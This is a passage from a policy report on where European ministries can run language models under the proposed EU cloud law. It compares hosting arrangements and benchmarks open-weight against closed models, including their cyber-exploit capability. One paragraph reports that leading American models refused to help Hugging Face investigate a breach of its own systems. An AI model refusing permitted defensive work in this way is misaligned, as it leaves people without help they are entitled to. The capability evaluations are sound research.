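The position is less clear for a government data centre that serves several ministries, because staff would draw on a shared pool of computing over a network, which is close to the definition of a cloud service. The proposal's separate rules for public bodies that share capacity through a planned "EuroCloud Federation" require public ownership of the hardware and limit fees to costs, but do not mention assurance levels. The Dutch ministries behind Vlam-chat would want to know whether those levels apply to shared data centres before the law takes effect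 for them.

### Who decides the level

A ministry would not set its own level. Each member state would assess its public sector within a year of the law's entry into force, and at least every two years after that:

1. It lists the public activities that use cloud services and contribute to "the preservation of public order". They must belong to a sector under the EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, such as energy, health or public administration, or to an area such as defence, border control, justice or policing.
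2. For each activity it weighs the sensitivity and amount of the data, the risk of unlawful access by a foreign state, and the damage an interruption would do.
3. It assigns the activity level 2, 3 or 4.
4. It sends the results to the Commission within three months and points out any departure from the Commission's method. The Commission can impose a different level.
5. If an activity has to move to another service, the move may take no more than 12 months.

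Activities that are not on the list need level 1. The Commission estimates that about 70% of public workloads would stay at that level, about 20% would need level 2 and about 1% would need level 4, which leaves about 9% for level 3. American-owned companies could therefore compete for up to about 90% of public workloads, provided that auditors approve the companies at level 2.

The phrase "public order" comes from trade law. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement obliges the EU to open many public contracts to suppliers from other signatories, including the United States. The agreement allows exceptions necessary to protect public morals, order or safety, and the Commission relies on that clause. The clause would not cover a rule that excluded foreign owners only to help European companies.

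The proposed system covers defence, although the GDPR and the AI Act largely exclude military matters. The Commission's method would have to specify how member states use the highest level for their most critical activities, and the proposal names defence as an example. Levels 3 and 4 should also be suitable for EU classified information, though a recognised level would not replace security accreditation. Member states would still decide how sensitive their information is and what may go into a cloud. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so some governments may resist letting the Commission overrule their assessment of a defence system.

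An authority may still buy an unrecognised service if no recognised one can do the job and no reasonable alternative exists, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. Officials who want the newest American model will probably try the first exception. They would have to show that the weaker recognised services cannot do the job, and that they did not write the tender to rule them out.

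### French and American systems

France already applies an ownership test through SecNumCloud, a label that its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards to cloud services that pass an evaluation. Since March 2022, a single shareholder from outside the EU has been limited to 24% of a provider's capital or votes, and all such shareholders together to 39%. Providers must also store data in the EU and run the service from there. French government departments that put particularly sensitive data in a commercial cloud are supposed to choose a service with this label or an equivalent one. In December 2025 ANSSI gave the label to S3NS, which is controlled by the French defence group Thales and runs Google's cloud software. SecNumCloud is therefore closest to CADA's level 3, where the owner must be European but the software may be American.

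Not all of France's partners have wanted such a rule. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency has been working on a common certificate for cloud services since 2019, but the EU has still not adopted it. Governments disagreed, among other things, about whether it should include ownership tests. CADA's levels 2 to 4 rely on this certificate, with national schemes used until it is adopted.

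The US Department of Defense grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the information they may hold. Impact level 2 covers public and other low-risk information, and level 4 covers controlled but unclassified information. Level 5 covers more sensitive unclassified information and some national security systems, and level 6 covers information classified up to secret. Each higher level has stricter requirements for security, staffing and separation from other customers. Foreign ownership matters less in practice because the main suppliers are American.

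A domestically owned provider may still rely on engineers abroad. In July 2025 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems, supervised by American "digital escorts" who often lacked the skills to judge what the engineers were doing. Microsoft stopped the practice within days. CADA's level 1 would also allow support from outside the EU if the provider can trace and control it, so a ministry that relies on level 1 should ask where the engineers are.

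### Objections to the proposal

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body whose members include Amazon and Google, calls the framework discriminatory. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that other critics, mostly from outside the EU, agree, while several European organisations support the proposal. The framework does treat companies differently by nationality, since at level 3 two services with identical security would get different results if one had an American parent. The Commission answers that the owner's nationality is part of the risk. The events of June 2026 support this, because Washington could give orders to Anthropic however well the company protected its servers. The Commission's argument is strongest for services whose loss or exposure would do serious public harm. It would be hard to make for a municipal library's catalogue, which helps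 explain why the Commission left ownership out of level 1.

Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future and Kristina Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, object from the other side. They argue in Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that the law would probably preserve the status quo, because level 1 activities, roughly 70% of the total, would never go through the full risk assessment, and American companies could remain at level 2. They also fear that the levels would act as a ceiling. Under the proposal, bodies whose work does not affect public order "shall use" level 1 services. A level 3 service would also satisfy that rule, but an authority that insisted on one might have to defend the choice against a losing bidder. Warso and Irion would let authorities demand higher levels for any activity, and would drop the public-order threshold or at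 least define it broadly.

Letting a ministry ask for more than the minimum seems sensible. Dropping the threshold is riskier because the Commission's defence under trade law depends on it. A very broad definition would also weaken that defence. Higher levels of independence would narrow the choice of services and probably raise prices, and most public services do not need them.

Warso and Irion found a gap in the limits on AI training that matters more for language models than for most cloud services. Levels 2 to 4 forbid providers from letting foreign-operated AI systems train on data "generated by using" the service. The ban does not clearly cover everything a customer uploads, and it does not expressly stop a provider from training its own models on that material inside the EU. The GDPR's processor rules would still protect the welfare files, but not a logistics report that names nobody,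 so the ministry should put an explicit ban on training into the contract whatever the level.

The law firm Covington warned on its blog Inside Global Tech that providers would not know which levels they had to meet until the member states had finished their assessments, and that public bodies might put off moving to the cloud in the meantime. Two countries could also set different levels for the same activity. The Commission could correct this by imposing a level, but Warso and Irion think it would already have too much power over the system and could give way to pressure from abroad. They would have an independent board of national authorities coordinate the system instead. Their worry is most plausible for the approval of foreign countries at level 3, which could easily become a bargaining chip in a trade dispute. They want the Commission to consult the public and publish its reasons before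 it approves a country.

Eurosmart (2026), an association of digital security companies, supports regular reassessment of recognised services and approved countries, because owners, supply chains and politics change. The proposal already provides for a yearly review of audits at levels 2 to 4, but it sets no timetable for reviewing countries. The Commission would have to act when it learned that a country no longer qualified, but by then a ministry might already have lost its service.

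In November, members of the European Parliament proposed their own changes to the law. They want it to give Europe greater control over essential technologies and help its tech industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026). The more the final text emphasises helping European industry, the easier it will be for American companies to argue that "public order" is a pretext.

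### The three jobs on the scale

The leaflet belongs at level 1 because its text is not secret and an official can write it by hand if the service fails. Staff would still have to use a chatbot whose provider is established in the EU and recognised at level 1, though the service could be American-owned.

The welfare files are harder to classify because the level depends heavily on how a government describes the activity. "Deciding welfare claims" involves health and income data on a large part of the population, and a long interruption could leave people without money for food, which is a good case for level 2. If the activity is described as "summarising documents", a failure merely slows caseworkers down, and a government under pressure to save money could leave it at level 1. Level 2 is the better choice because the files are equally sensitive whatever the software does with them. The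 ministry should then look closely at how an American-owned bidder proposes to prevent foreign access to prompts that its machines must read. If the bidder offers only a contractual promise, the ministry would do better with a European-owned provider. If the government settles on level 1, the ministry could still ask for stronger protection under Article 28 of the GDPR.

The logistics reports need at least level 3, because it requires staff who are EU citizens, with security clearance where appropriate, and excludes most foreign owners. Level 3 might be enough for routine stock lists. Reports that show where units are moving need level 4, since an army that depends on them can't risk a foreign software supplier withholding updates in a crisis. But if Nvidia's software disqualifies a service from level 4, there may be no hosted service to buy, and the defence ministry would have to use an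 exception or run the model itself. A ministry that runs its own model would have no auditor or recognised level, and would have to check who writes each piece of software and whether anyone outside can change it remotely.

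## Choosing where the model runs

Once a ministry knows how much independence a job needs, it can rule out some of the places where a model could run. The table lists six arrangements, ordered from the least ministry control to the most. For a European ministry, "foreign company" means one like Google or Microsoft. An air-gapped installation has no connection to the internet or to the supplier's own network.

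| Arrangement | Who can read the data | Whom a foreign state can order to hand it over | Who can end the service | Who installs fixes | Which models are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | The provider, which may also train on it | The provider | The provider or its government | The provider | The provider's newest, with usage limits |
| Business service with regional storage and limited retention | The provider, while it answers and as long as it keeps a copy | The provider, for whatever it still holds | The provider or its government | The provider | Those the provider offers in the region |
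| Foreign company's cloud run by a local partner | The partner | The foreign company, if it has a way in; the partner, if it does business abroad | The partner at once; the foreign company or its government gradually, by withholding software | The partner, with the foreign company's updates | Those the foreign company releases to the partner |
| Foreign company's closed model, air-gapped | The ministry and whoever runs the machines for it | Nobody who holds a copy, unless the company's staff have had access | The foreign company or its government, gradually, by withholding updates | The ministry's staff, with the foreign company's updates | Those the company sells for offline use |
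| Domestic company's model on the ministry's machines | The ministry and any company engineers it lets in | The company, if it has copies and does business abroad | The company, gradually, unless the ministry may keep the weights | The ministry's staff, with the company's updates | That company's models |
| Open weights on the ministry's machines | The ministry | Nobody | Nobody outside, though hardware wears out | The ministry's staff, with updates from open-source projects and chip makers | Any open-weight model that fits the hardware |

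Domestic courts and regulators can demand the data or stop the service under every option in the table. The options further down require more work from the ministry. It installs nothing to use a chatbot, but if it runs open weights on its own machines, its staff must fix any problems themselves, including at night.

### Public chatbots and business services

Officials who use public chatbots usually do so through personal accounts, so the ministry has no contract with the provider and cannot see what they paste in. Bans have not stopped this use, and Wachsmann and colleagues cite evidence that German civil servants use AI tools their managers have not provided. A ministry that wants staff to give up public chatbots therefore has to offer something they find nearly as good.

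A business service can run the same model under a contract that fixes the storage region and the retention period. The provider still reads every prompt. Jarnecki's *European Cloud Adoption for National Security* (2025), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the usual division of security, in which the provider secures the infrastructure and server hardware and the customer protects its own data and passwords. A stolen password exposes the stored chats wherever the data centre is.

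The United States can use a service like this for military work because its suppliers are domestic. In December 2025 the Department of Defense opened GenAI.mil, a website where about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial models for unclassified work. It started with Google's Gemini and later added models from xAI and OpenAI. These companies answer mainly to American law, and if the department has a dispute with one supplier, as it did with Anthropic, it can move its staff to another's model. A European ministry that built the same website with the same suppliers could also switch models, but it would still depend on companies under American law.

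### A foreign cloud with a local operator

European governments have tried for years to combine American technology with local control. Fortune (2021) reported that T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, would run a "sovereign cloud" with Google for German public bodies, carmakers and health care. France has a similar service, Thales's S3NS, and the IT company Bechtle plans to start selling a German counterpart by Thales and Google at the end of 2026.

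Under such an arrangement, the foreign company writes the software, while the partner runs the machines and employs the administrators. An American warrant served on Google would reach the data only if Google could retrieve them from the partner's machines, for example while providing remote support. The partner would still need Google's updates and could offer only the models Google released to it.

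Companies use the same label for a weaker arrangement, in which the foreign company sets up a local subsidiary. On 1 November 2026 the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said on television that American suppliers now build sovereign solutions that no data leaves. Beckedahl (2026) replied in *Souveränitäswashing erreicht die Bundesregierung* that offers like Amazon's and Microsoft's amount to a German company with German staff and a new label, with the same corporation behind it. He added that the CLOUD Act also reaches subsidiaries, which is true at least where the parent can retrieve their data. Jarnecki found no common definition of "sovereign cloud" in the EU or NATO, so a ministry should ask a bidder who owns the operator and who employs its administrators.

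Jarnecki thinks European governments often overstate the danger from the CLOUD Act and should worry more about dependence and exposure to geopolitics. He interviewed 51 people from government, companies and civil society for the paper, which Amazon's cloud division supported. Amazon has an interest in the first conclusion, so it calls for some caution, but the second is harder to dismiss because it doesn't help Amazon.

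### Google's air-gapped cloud for the German armed forces

The Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, gets its computing from BWI, a company owned by the federal government. In 2025 BWI signed a framework agreement for Google's air-gapped cloud. According to heise online's *Bundeswehr relies on Google Cloud*, BWI is to set up two physically separate installations for open and protected data in the Bundeswehr's own data centres by the end of 2027. BWI and Google have not said what the agreement costs.

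The Bundeswehr chose Google mainly to run software from the German company SAP, which it uses for logistics and administration, rather than for AI. SAP's newer platform runs only on certain clouds, and OpenStack, the best-known open-source alternative, is not one of them. BWI's chief executive, Frank Leidenberger, calls Google one part of a "multi-cloud approach", and Xpert.Digital reports that the cloud is also meant to speed up future AI services. Google already sells its Gemini models for air-gapped installations, so the Bundeswehr could in principle run a closed American model there. Soldiers' prompts would go to a Bundeswehr data centre, and Google's staff would not see them.

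Germany's intelligence services want the same product. *Deutsche Geheimdienste setzen auf Cloud-System von Google* (Flade and Pinkert, 2026) reported on 26 October that the foreign, domestic and military services plan a shared cloud in which Google would play a major part. Staff in one service can sometimes read another's classified documents only on special systems in particular offices. The new cloud is to hold information up to *Geheim* (secret), two grades above the marking on most restricted logistics reports, according to Frischholz's *Gemeinsame Geheimdienst-Cloud*. It would cost at least €500 million. The services wanted to start in the first quarter of 2027 but will be late, because the federal IT security office, the BSI, has not yet approved several components.

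The Bundeswehr has been stricter with Palantir, an American company whose software combines and analyses data from many sources. On 28 April 2026 Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the Bundeswehr's cyber service, ruled out Palantir for a planned military cloud and AI project. He said it was currently "unthinkable" to give industry staff access to national datasets, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Will Not Use Palantir for Military Cloud and AI Project* (2026). The Bundeswehr is looking at European alternatives, while police in three German states still use Palantir's software.

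Google and Palantir are both American, so the Bundeswehr seems to have cared more about who works on the system than about who wrote the software. The two decisions concerned different projects, and Palantir also failed other requirements that Daum did not spell out. A ministry can still apply his test to any language model it is offered. If the supplier's engineers must come in to adapt the model or find faults, they will probably see prompts.

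### Whether an air-gapped foreign product is sovereign

On 2 November 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said Google's technology was sovereign enough for the intelligence services. "We can make European sovereignty possible with an American provider too," he said, according to *Vertrauen ist kein Update* (2026), a blog post that criticises him and draws on German coverage. Anadolu Ajansı's *Alman istihbarat kurumları gizli veri alışverişi için Google bulut sistemi kurmayı planlıyor* (2026) reports that the domestic intelligence service also dismissed concerns about depending on an American company. Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann, who chairs the European Parliament's defence committee, saw only minimal security risks in the Bundeswehr's cloud because the Bundeswehr would keep operational control of the data, according to osna.fm's *German Military's Google Deal Faces Political Backlash*.

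The opponents include politicians from Merz's own Christian Democrats. In heise online's *Dependencies in the Bundeswehr*, one of them, Roderich Kiesewetter, compares the cloud to the F-35 fighter jet, which Germany is buying and which will depend on the United States for maintenance and updates. Konstantin von Notz of the Greens fears that what happened to the ICC prosecutor's email could happen to the military. Arne Schönbohm, a former head of the BSI, would rather use German companies such as SAP and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. But SAP's technical requirements led the Bundeswehr to Google, so buying more from SAP would not by itself have solved the problem.

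Few of the critics doubt that an air gap protects the data. Even Falk Steiner, a heise online journalist who mocked Merz's assurance, concedes this. The critics worry about updates, which only Google can write and which pose two separate dangers.

An update could contain something harmful. Leidenberger says BWI checks updates carefully before installing them. Sven Herpig of the think tank Interface asks whether a German operator can judge what an update will do at all. BWI can test an update on a separate system and watch how it behaves, but would have more trouble finding a function that stays hidden until a certain date, particularly without the complete source code. Herpig also finds it unclear how large a change has to be before the BSI must approve the system again. Requiring approval for every update would delay fixes, but if few updates need it, the BSI may be vouching for software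 it has never examined.

The updates could also stop. Critics call this a "soft kill switch", because nobody turns anything off. *Vertrauen ist kein Update* cites a heise online report that the intelligence services would then have to move to another system within a few months. Google says in *Informationen zu VergabeBeschG, Cybersicherheit, Sovereign Cloud, AI-Mode*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, that the air-gapped product "in principle" manages without updates.

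Both statements could be true. The software would probably keep running, but known flaws would accumulate, and eventually the security authority would no longer accept the system for secret data. The air gap gives a ministry more time because attackers on the internet can't reach the flaws, but malware can still get in. By most accounts, the Stuxnet worm reached an isolated Iranian uranium plant on USB sticks. A ministry could find out how much time it has by leaving a test installation without updates for six months and asking the security authority whether it would still approve the system. It should also make sure that the licence doesn't expire if the supplier stops delivering.

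American export controls would apply more clearly to an air-gapped installation in Germany than they did to Anthropic's hosted models in June 2026, because sending software to Germany is plainly an export. But such an installation would have kept running during the 19 days when Anthropic's customers had no access to Fable 5, so it protects a ministry well in a short dispute with Washington, though badly in a long one.

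BWI can run Google's cloud and switch it off, which is half of what sovereign AI requires. It can't make important changes to the software, and replacing it would mean finding another platform that SAP supports and moving everything there. Merz was right about the data but overstated control over the software. Techzine's *Google to provide air-gapped Distributed Cloud to German Bundeswehr* calls the product "a true sovereign cloud", but Google says in its own paper that it does not claim to have "the" sovereign offer and that it has solutions for different requirements concerning data, software and operations.

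### A French model on French machines

On 8 January 2026, France's defence ministry announced a framework agreement that lets the armed forces use models, software and services from Mistral, a French developer. Public bodies under the ministry, such as the atomic energy commission and the navy's hydrographic service, can use them too. Mistral says its products will run on France's own infrastructure (Marchandon, 2026, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*). The agreement runs for three years under the ministry's AI agency, and its value is secret, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*.

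An American order to Mistral could not switch off a model that already runs on French military machines, and it would expose no prompts unless Mistral had copies of them. The French government also has far more influence over Mistral than over Google. But the ministry still depends on one company, which could fail, change its terms or be sold to a foreign buyer. The ministry's best protection is the right to keep using the model files after the three years end. A ministry with only a subscription would have to negotiate again, much as it would with a foreign supplier.

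Mistral also plans to fine-tune models on defence data, training them further to handle military vocabulary and documents better. Either the company's engineers would work with the data, or the ministry's staff would have to do the training. Daum objected to access by industry staff, so a German ministry that followed him strictly would have to do the training itself, even with a German supplier. France seems more willing to let a French company work with its data. The ministry should keep the fine-tuned weights on its own machines, since they may be as sensitive as the data, and forbid Mistral to use them for other customers.

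### What German federal projects have done

Running an open-weight model on government hardware is already common in Germany. Wachsmann and colleagues, from a centre at the Fraunhofer research institute FOKUS, identified 85 projects that appeared to use language models among the 182 AI projects listed in a federal register on 1 February 2025. They sent the project managers an online questionnaire, open from 13 to 28 February. Sixty answered, of whom 33 used language models and had completed the form. The researchers also interviewed staff from five projects in more depth, and scored the projects on 21 indicators, such as how many alternative models a project had and where its suppliers were based.

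Seventeen of the 33 projects ran the model locally. Others used an IT service provider, the application's supplier or a public cloud, but none reported servers outside the EU. The models they named most often were:

| Model family | Projects | Developer's country | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 11 | United States | Open |
| Mistral | 7 | France | Open |
| OpenAI's models | 5 | United States | Closed |
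| DeepSeek | 3 | China | Open |

Two thirds of the open-weight choices were models from outside Europe. When the researchers asked the managers to divide 100 points among their reasons for choosing a model, performance received about 20 on average and cost about 12. Geopolitics counted for less, and it received more than ten points in only six projects.

The researchers concluded that the administration could replace its models with low to medium effort, but their detailed results are less reassuring. Only 11 projects could switch between different developers' models within their application. The projects averaged about 40 out of 100 on the ability to replace the model itself. The scoring assumed that projects running their own hardware can switch more easily, and did not count the cost of switching. All the figures come from the projects' own accounts, and fewer than half of the projects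 were in regular use at the time.

The managers rated their teams' AI skills at about 6 out of 10 and their legal skills at about 5, and some teams had little or no technical expertise. The lack of skills matters most with local hosting, because the team has to notice security flaws, install the fixes and check that the model still works. Few ministries could justify a team on call around the clock for a summariser that a few hundred people use, and several projects asked for shared AI infrastructure with trained staff.

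### The federal platform from Telekom and SAP

In May 2026 the German digital ministry commissioned infrastructure of this kind from Deutsche Telekom and SAP, after Google and the German IT company adesso had withdrawn complaints against the award. The contract is worth up to €250 million, according to EU procurement notices cited in *KI-Cloud und GovTech* (Cornelißen, 2026). The platform is open to the federal government, the states and the municipalities. One of its first applications will be KIPITZ, an assistant that summarises and translates documents for federal staff, according to Langkamp's announcement, *Telekom to Build Sovereign AI Platform for the German Federal Government*.

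The platform runs on Telekom's infrastructure and the authorities are its customers, so strictly speaking Telekom controls it, although Wildberger described it as "infrastructure that we control ourselves". The authorities will need processor contracts, and they can't decide alone when to install an update or retire a model. Telekom promises that its public cloud processes data only in German data centres. But it is the majority owner of T-Mobile US, one of the largest American mobile networks, so an American court might well claim jurisdiction over it. The court would still have to find that Telekom must produce German government data held in Germany, and Telekom could point to Article 48 of the GDPR.

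A platform from a German company can also run foreign models. If it offers open-weight ones, an authority could move the same model to another data centre when the contract ends, whereas moving a closed model would require the developer's consent.

### An arrangement for each of the three jobs

The ministry can draft the leaflet with a business service, even an American one. The text will be public anyway, so the ministry can use a strong model and switch suppliers if one becomes unavailable. A public chatbot would draft the leaflet just as well, but a business contract would also cover a claimant's letter if someone pasted one in. For the same reason, the ministry should ask for zero retention and storage in Europe, although the leaflet needs neither.

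For the welfare files, an open-weight model in a government data centre is the best choice if it summarises them well enough. The ministry would avoid transferring data abroad and could keep the same version for years. A government IT provider that serves many authorities can afford the staff that a single ministry lacks. If no public data centre has room, a European-owned platform is the next best choice. An air-gapped foreign installation would also protect the files, but it is expensive given the small risk that the United States would demand a claimant's data.

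If the open models prove too weak for the welfare files, the ministry should consider a domestic developer's closed model before a foreign cloud with a local partner. With either, it should insist on a deadline for the supplier to announce that it is retiring a model version.

The logistics reports belong on accredited military machines run by military or government staff, using either an open-weight model or a domestic developer's model that the ministry has the right to keep. One data centre is not enough. After Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine moved critical government registries into private and public clouds to keep them running under cyber and missile attack, as Jarnecki describes. Estonia keeps copies of state data abroad in a "data embassy". A defence ministry could keep a second copy of the model and the reports at a distant military site or with a trusted ally, and run a smaller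 model on machines that travel with the brigade.

The choice of model alone won't determine how independent Germany's military logistics are from foreign suppliers. The Bundeswehr uses SAP for logistics and has chosen Google's cloud to run SAP's platform. If Google's updates stopped permanently, a local model could still summarise the reports it already had, but the Bundeswehr would have to find somewhere else to run its supply-tracking system.

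## Testing whether an open-weight model does the job

A government data centre suits the welfare files only if it can run a model that summarises them well enough. Whether open-weight models are good enough is probably the most disputed question about local hosting, partly because the two sides are thinking of different tasks.

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that open models have caught up with commercial ones for most tasks, so a government that has the weights can use them on its own terms, and no supplier can withdraw the model or change the conditions of use. He thinks the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic could not have arisen over OpenAI's gpt-oss models, because the department can run them on air-gapped classified systems without dealing with OpenAI.

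Grogan is largely right about control, though a ministry would still depend on foreign chips and on the developer's next release. But keeping a copy of the weights only guarantees access to the model as it is. A model that leaves disabilities out of summaries will still do so on the ministry's own servers. His argument therefore depends on the claim that open models have caught up, which the measurements don't support.

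Sceptics say the gap matters most for long multi-step work, coding, cyber defence and smaller languages. They also say the best open models are far too big for an army to run in the field. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has about 3 trillion parameters, or weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

Both sides could find support in the reception of its predecessor, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Users of Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, ranked it above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It also cost 40% less, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. A week later, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the results of a joint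 test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model was significantly worse than the newest closed models at writing code that exploits software flaws. It scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. A model can write answers that people like and still be poor at breaking into software, so the two results are compatible.

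### The latest measurements

Evaluators usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as time. They take an open-weight model's score, find the first closed model that reached it, and count the days between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

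Other groups use their own tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of general capability, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) report its results for cybersecurity in *The Epoch Brief*. CAISI (2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. AISI measures hacking ability, most recently in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

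| Evaluator, 2026 | What the test covers | Open-weight model | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | General ability | Average of the best models since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July | General ability | GLM-5.2 | Level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025 |
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
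| Mantell and Stewart, October | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka, December | General ability, American models only | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| AISI, December | Long simulated attacks on networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Level with Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026 |

The open model scored 337 on Raschka's index, against 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 scored 160, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171, though some models' scores come from only a few tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by the rival developer Anthropic, reports that in September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

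A ministry that rules out Chinese weights has to accept a model further behind the closed ones. In December the best American open model was about three months behind the best Chinese one, which put it twice as far behind the closed models.

In spring, CAISI's estimate was twice Epoch AI's. CAISI tested one model and Epoch AI averaged several, but the choice of tests probably mattered too. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, and the answers can end up in its training data, so CAISI keeps some of its tests secret. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, described the model's coding ability as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a software test that CAISI wrote, it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Suppliers normally quote results from public tests, so a ministry has good reason to write its own test and keep it private.

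### What a gap in months means for a particular job

CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 vary so much by task that an average would hide most of what a buyer needs to know. The scores below are in percent and include two closed models for comparison. Mythos Preview, the stronger of the two, was available only to selected partners.

| Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
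| Advanced school mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| Fixing reported faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting a program in another programming language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on part of the Chrome browser (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

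On the first two tasks all three models score close to the maximum, so the open model loses almost nothing by being months behind. On the last two it gets about half of Mythos Preview's score or less. A lag matters most on tasks where models are still improving fast. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best score on its test of visual reasoning, which uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Open models were about seven months behind, which would have meant a gap of about 36 percentage points if progress had been steady.

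A gap measured in months also compares the open model with an older closed one, while the ministry would be choosing between the open model and today's closed ones. yaroslavvb (2026) makes this point in *How far behind is open-source AI?* In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had just reached 60. Epoch AI gives laypeople a more useful measure by comparing the average gap since January, 8 points, with the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. An official whose letters got no better with the move from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 would probably not notice the gap either.

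For many office jobs, a model only has to be good enough, even if newer ones are better. A comment under *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that once a model passes a certain threshold in programming, it may serve a cost-conscious user well, especially one who checks its work. The newsletter Interconnects describes a similar pattern, in which open models make a task much cheaper once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Open models almost certainly became good enough for the ministry's leaflet some time ago. They can probably also summarise a short welfare file well enough, because the facts are in the file. A 300-page file with contradictory dates and three changes of household is closer to multi-step work, and none of the benchmarks above contains one.

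The little evidence on longer office work is unfavourable to open models. Researchers at Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt. No model reliably met the researchers' standards, but Mantell and Stewart report that the best closed models did well on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. Eleven tasks from one research group can't show much about ministry work, but a ministry that wants a model to gather documents, compare them and write a report will probably find a bigger gap between open and closed models than one that only wants summaries.

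For cyber defence, the scores support the sceptics, but a high-scoring model doesn't help a defender if it refuses to do the work. CAISI tested the closed models with the providers' outer safeguards switched off, whereas ordinary customers use them with the safeguards on. When Hugging Face investigated a recent breach of its systems, the leading American models refused to help, and it used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A defence ministry might therefore want a local model for this work even if a hosted one is more capable.

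*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) warns that commercial models may do worse in minority languages because there is little text to train them on, so choosing a hosted model may not help. A government can take an open model and train it further on its own language. Singapore funded the SEA-LION models for languages such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, and Malaysia's ILMU AI beats global models on Malay-language benchmarks. Lu and colleagues drew on their own work on SEA-LION and the Swiss model Apertus, so they are not neutral about local models, and a good score on language tests may not carry over to administrative text. A ministry that receives claims in several languages should count the results for each separately, because a model could misread every Frisian claim and still have a good average.

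### A small local model on White House papers

Published tests on real government documents seem to be rare. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026), from the University of Amsterdam, reports one on finding sentences to black out before documents are released to the public, a job that officials would hesitate to give to a hosted service. The local model in the test was small enough to run on a single graphics card.

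American law lets agencies withhold text containing internal opinions or advice given before a decision. For example, they could withhold a sentence suggesting that the president announce an expansion of a volunteer programme, but not an estimate of how many prisoners wrongly receive benefits. The test used 4,502 sentences from documents and emails of two officials in the Clinton White House, of which specialists had marked 1,291 (29%) as protected.

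The researchers compared Qwen3.5 9B, an open-weight model of about 9 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, with Google's hosted Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tried eight ways of prompting each model, from asking a bare question to having several copies of the model check one another. They cared most about recall, the share of protected sentences that a model finds, because releasing something secret usually does more harm than hiding too much. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are protected. The F2 score combines recall and precision, giving recall more weight.

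| Model and prompt | Recall | Precision | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, bare question | 0.458 | 0.708 | 0.493 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, best prompt | 0.800 | 0.542 | 0.731 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bare question (its best) | 0.808 | 0.554 | 0.740 |
| BERT, an older kind of model trained for the task | 0.710 | 0.730 | 0.714 |

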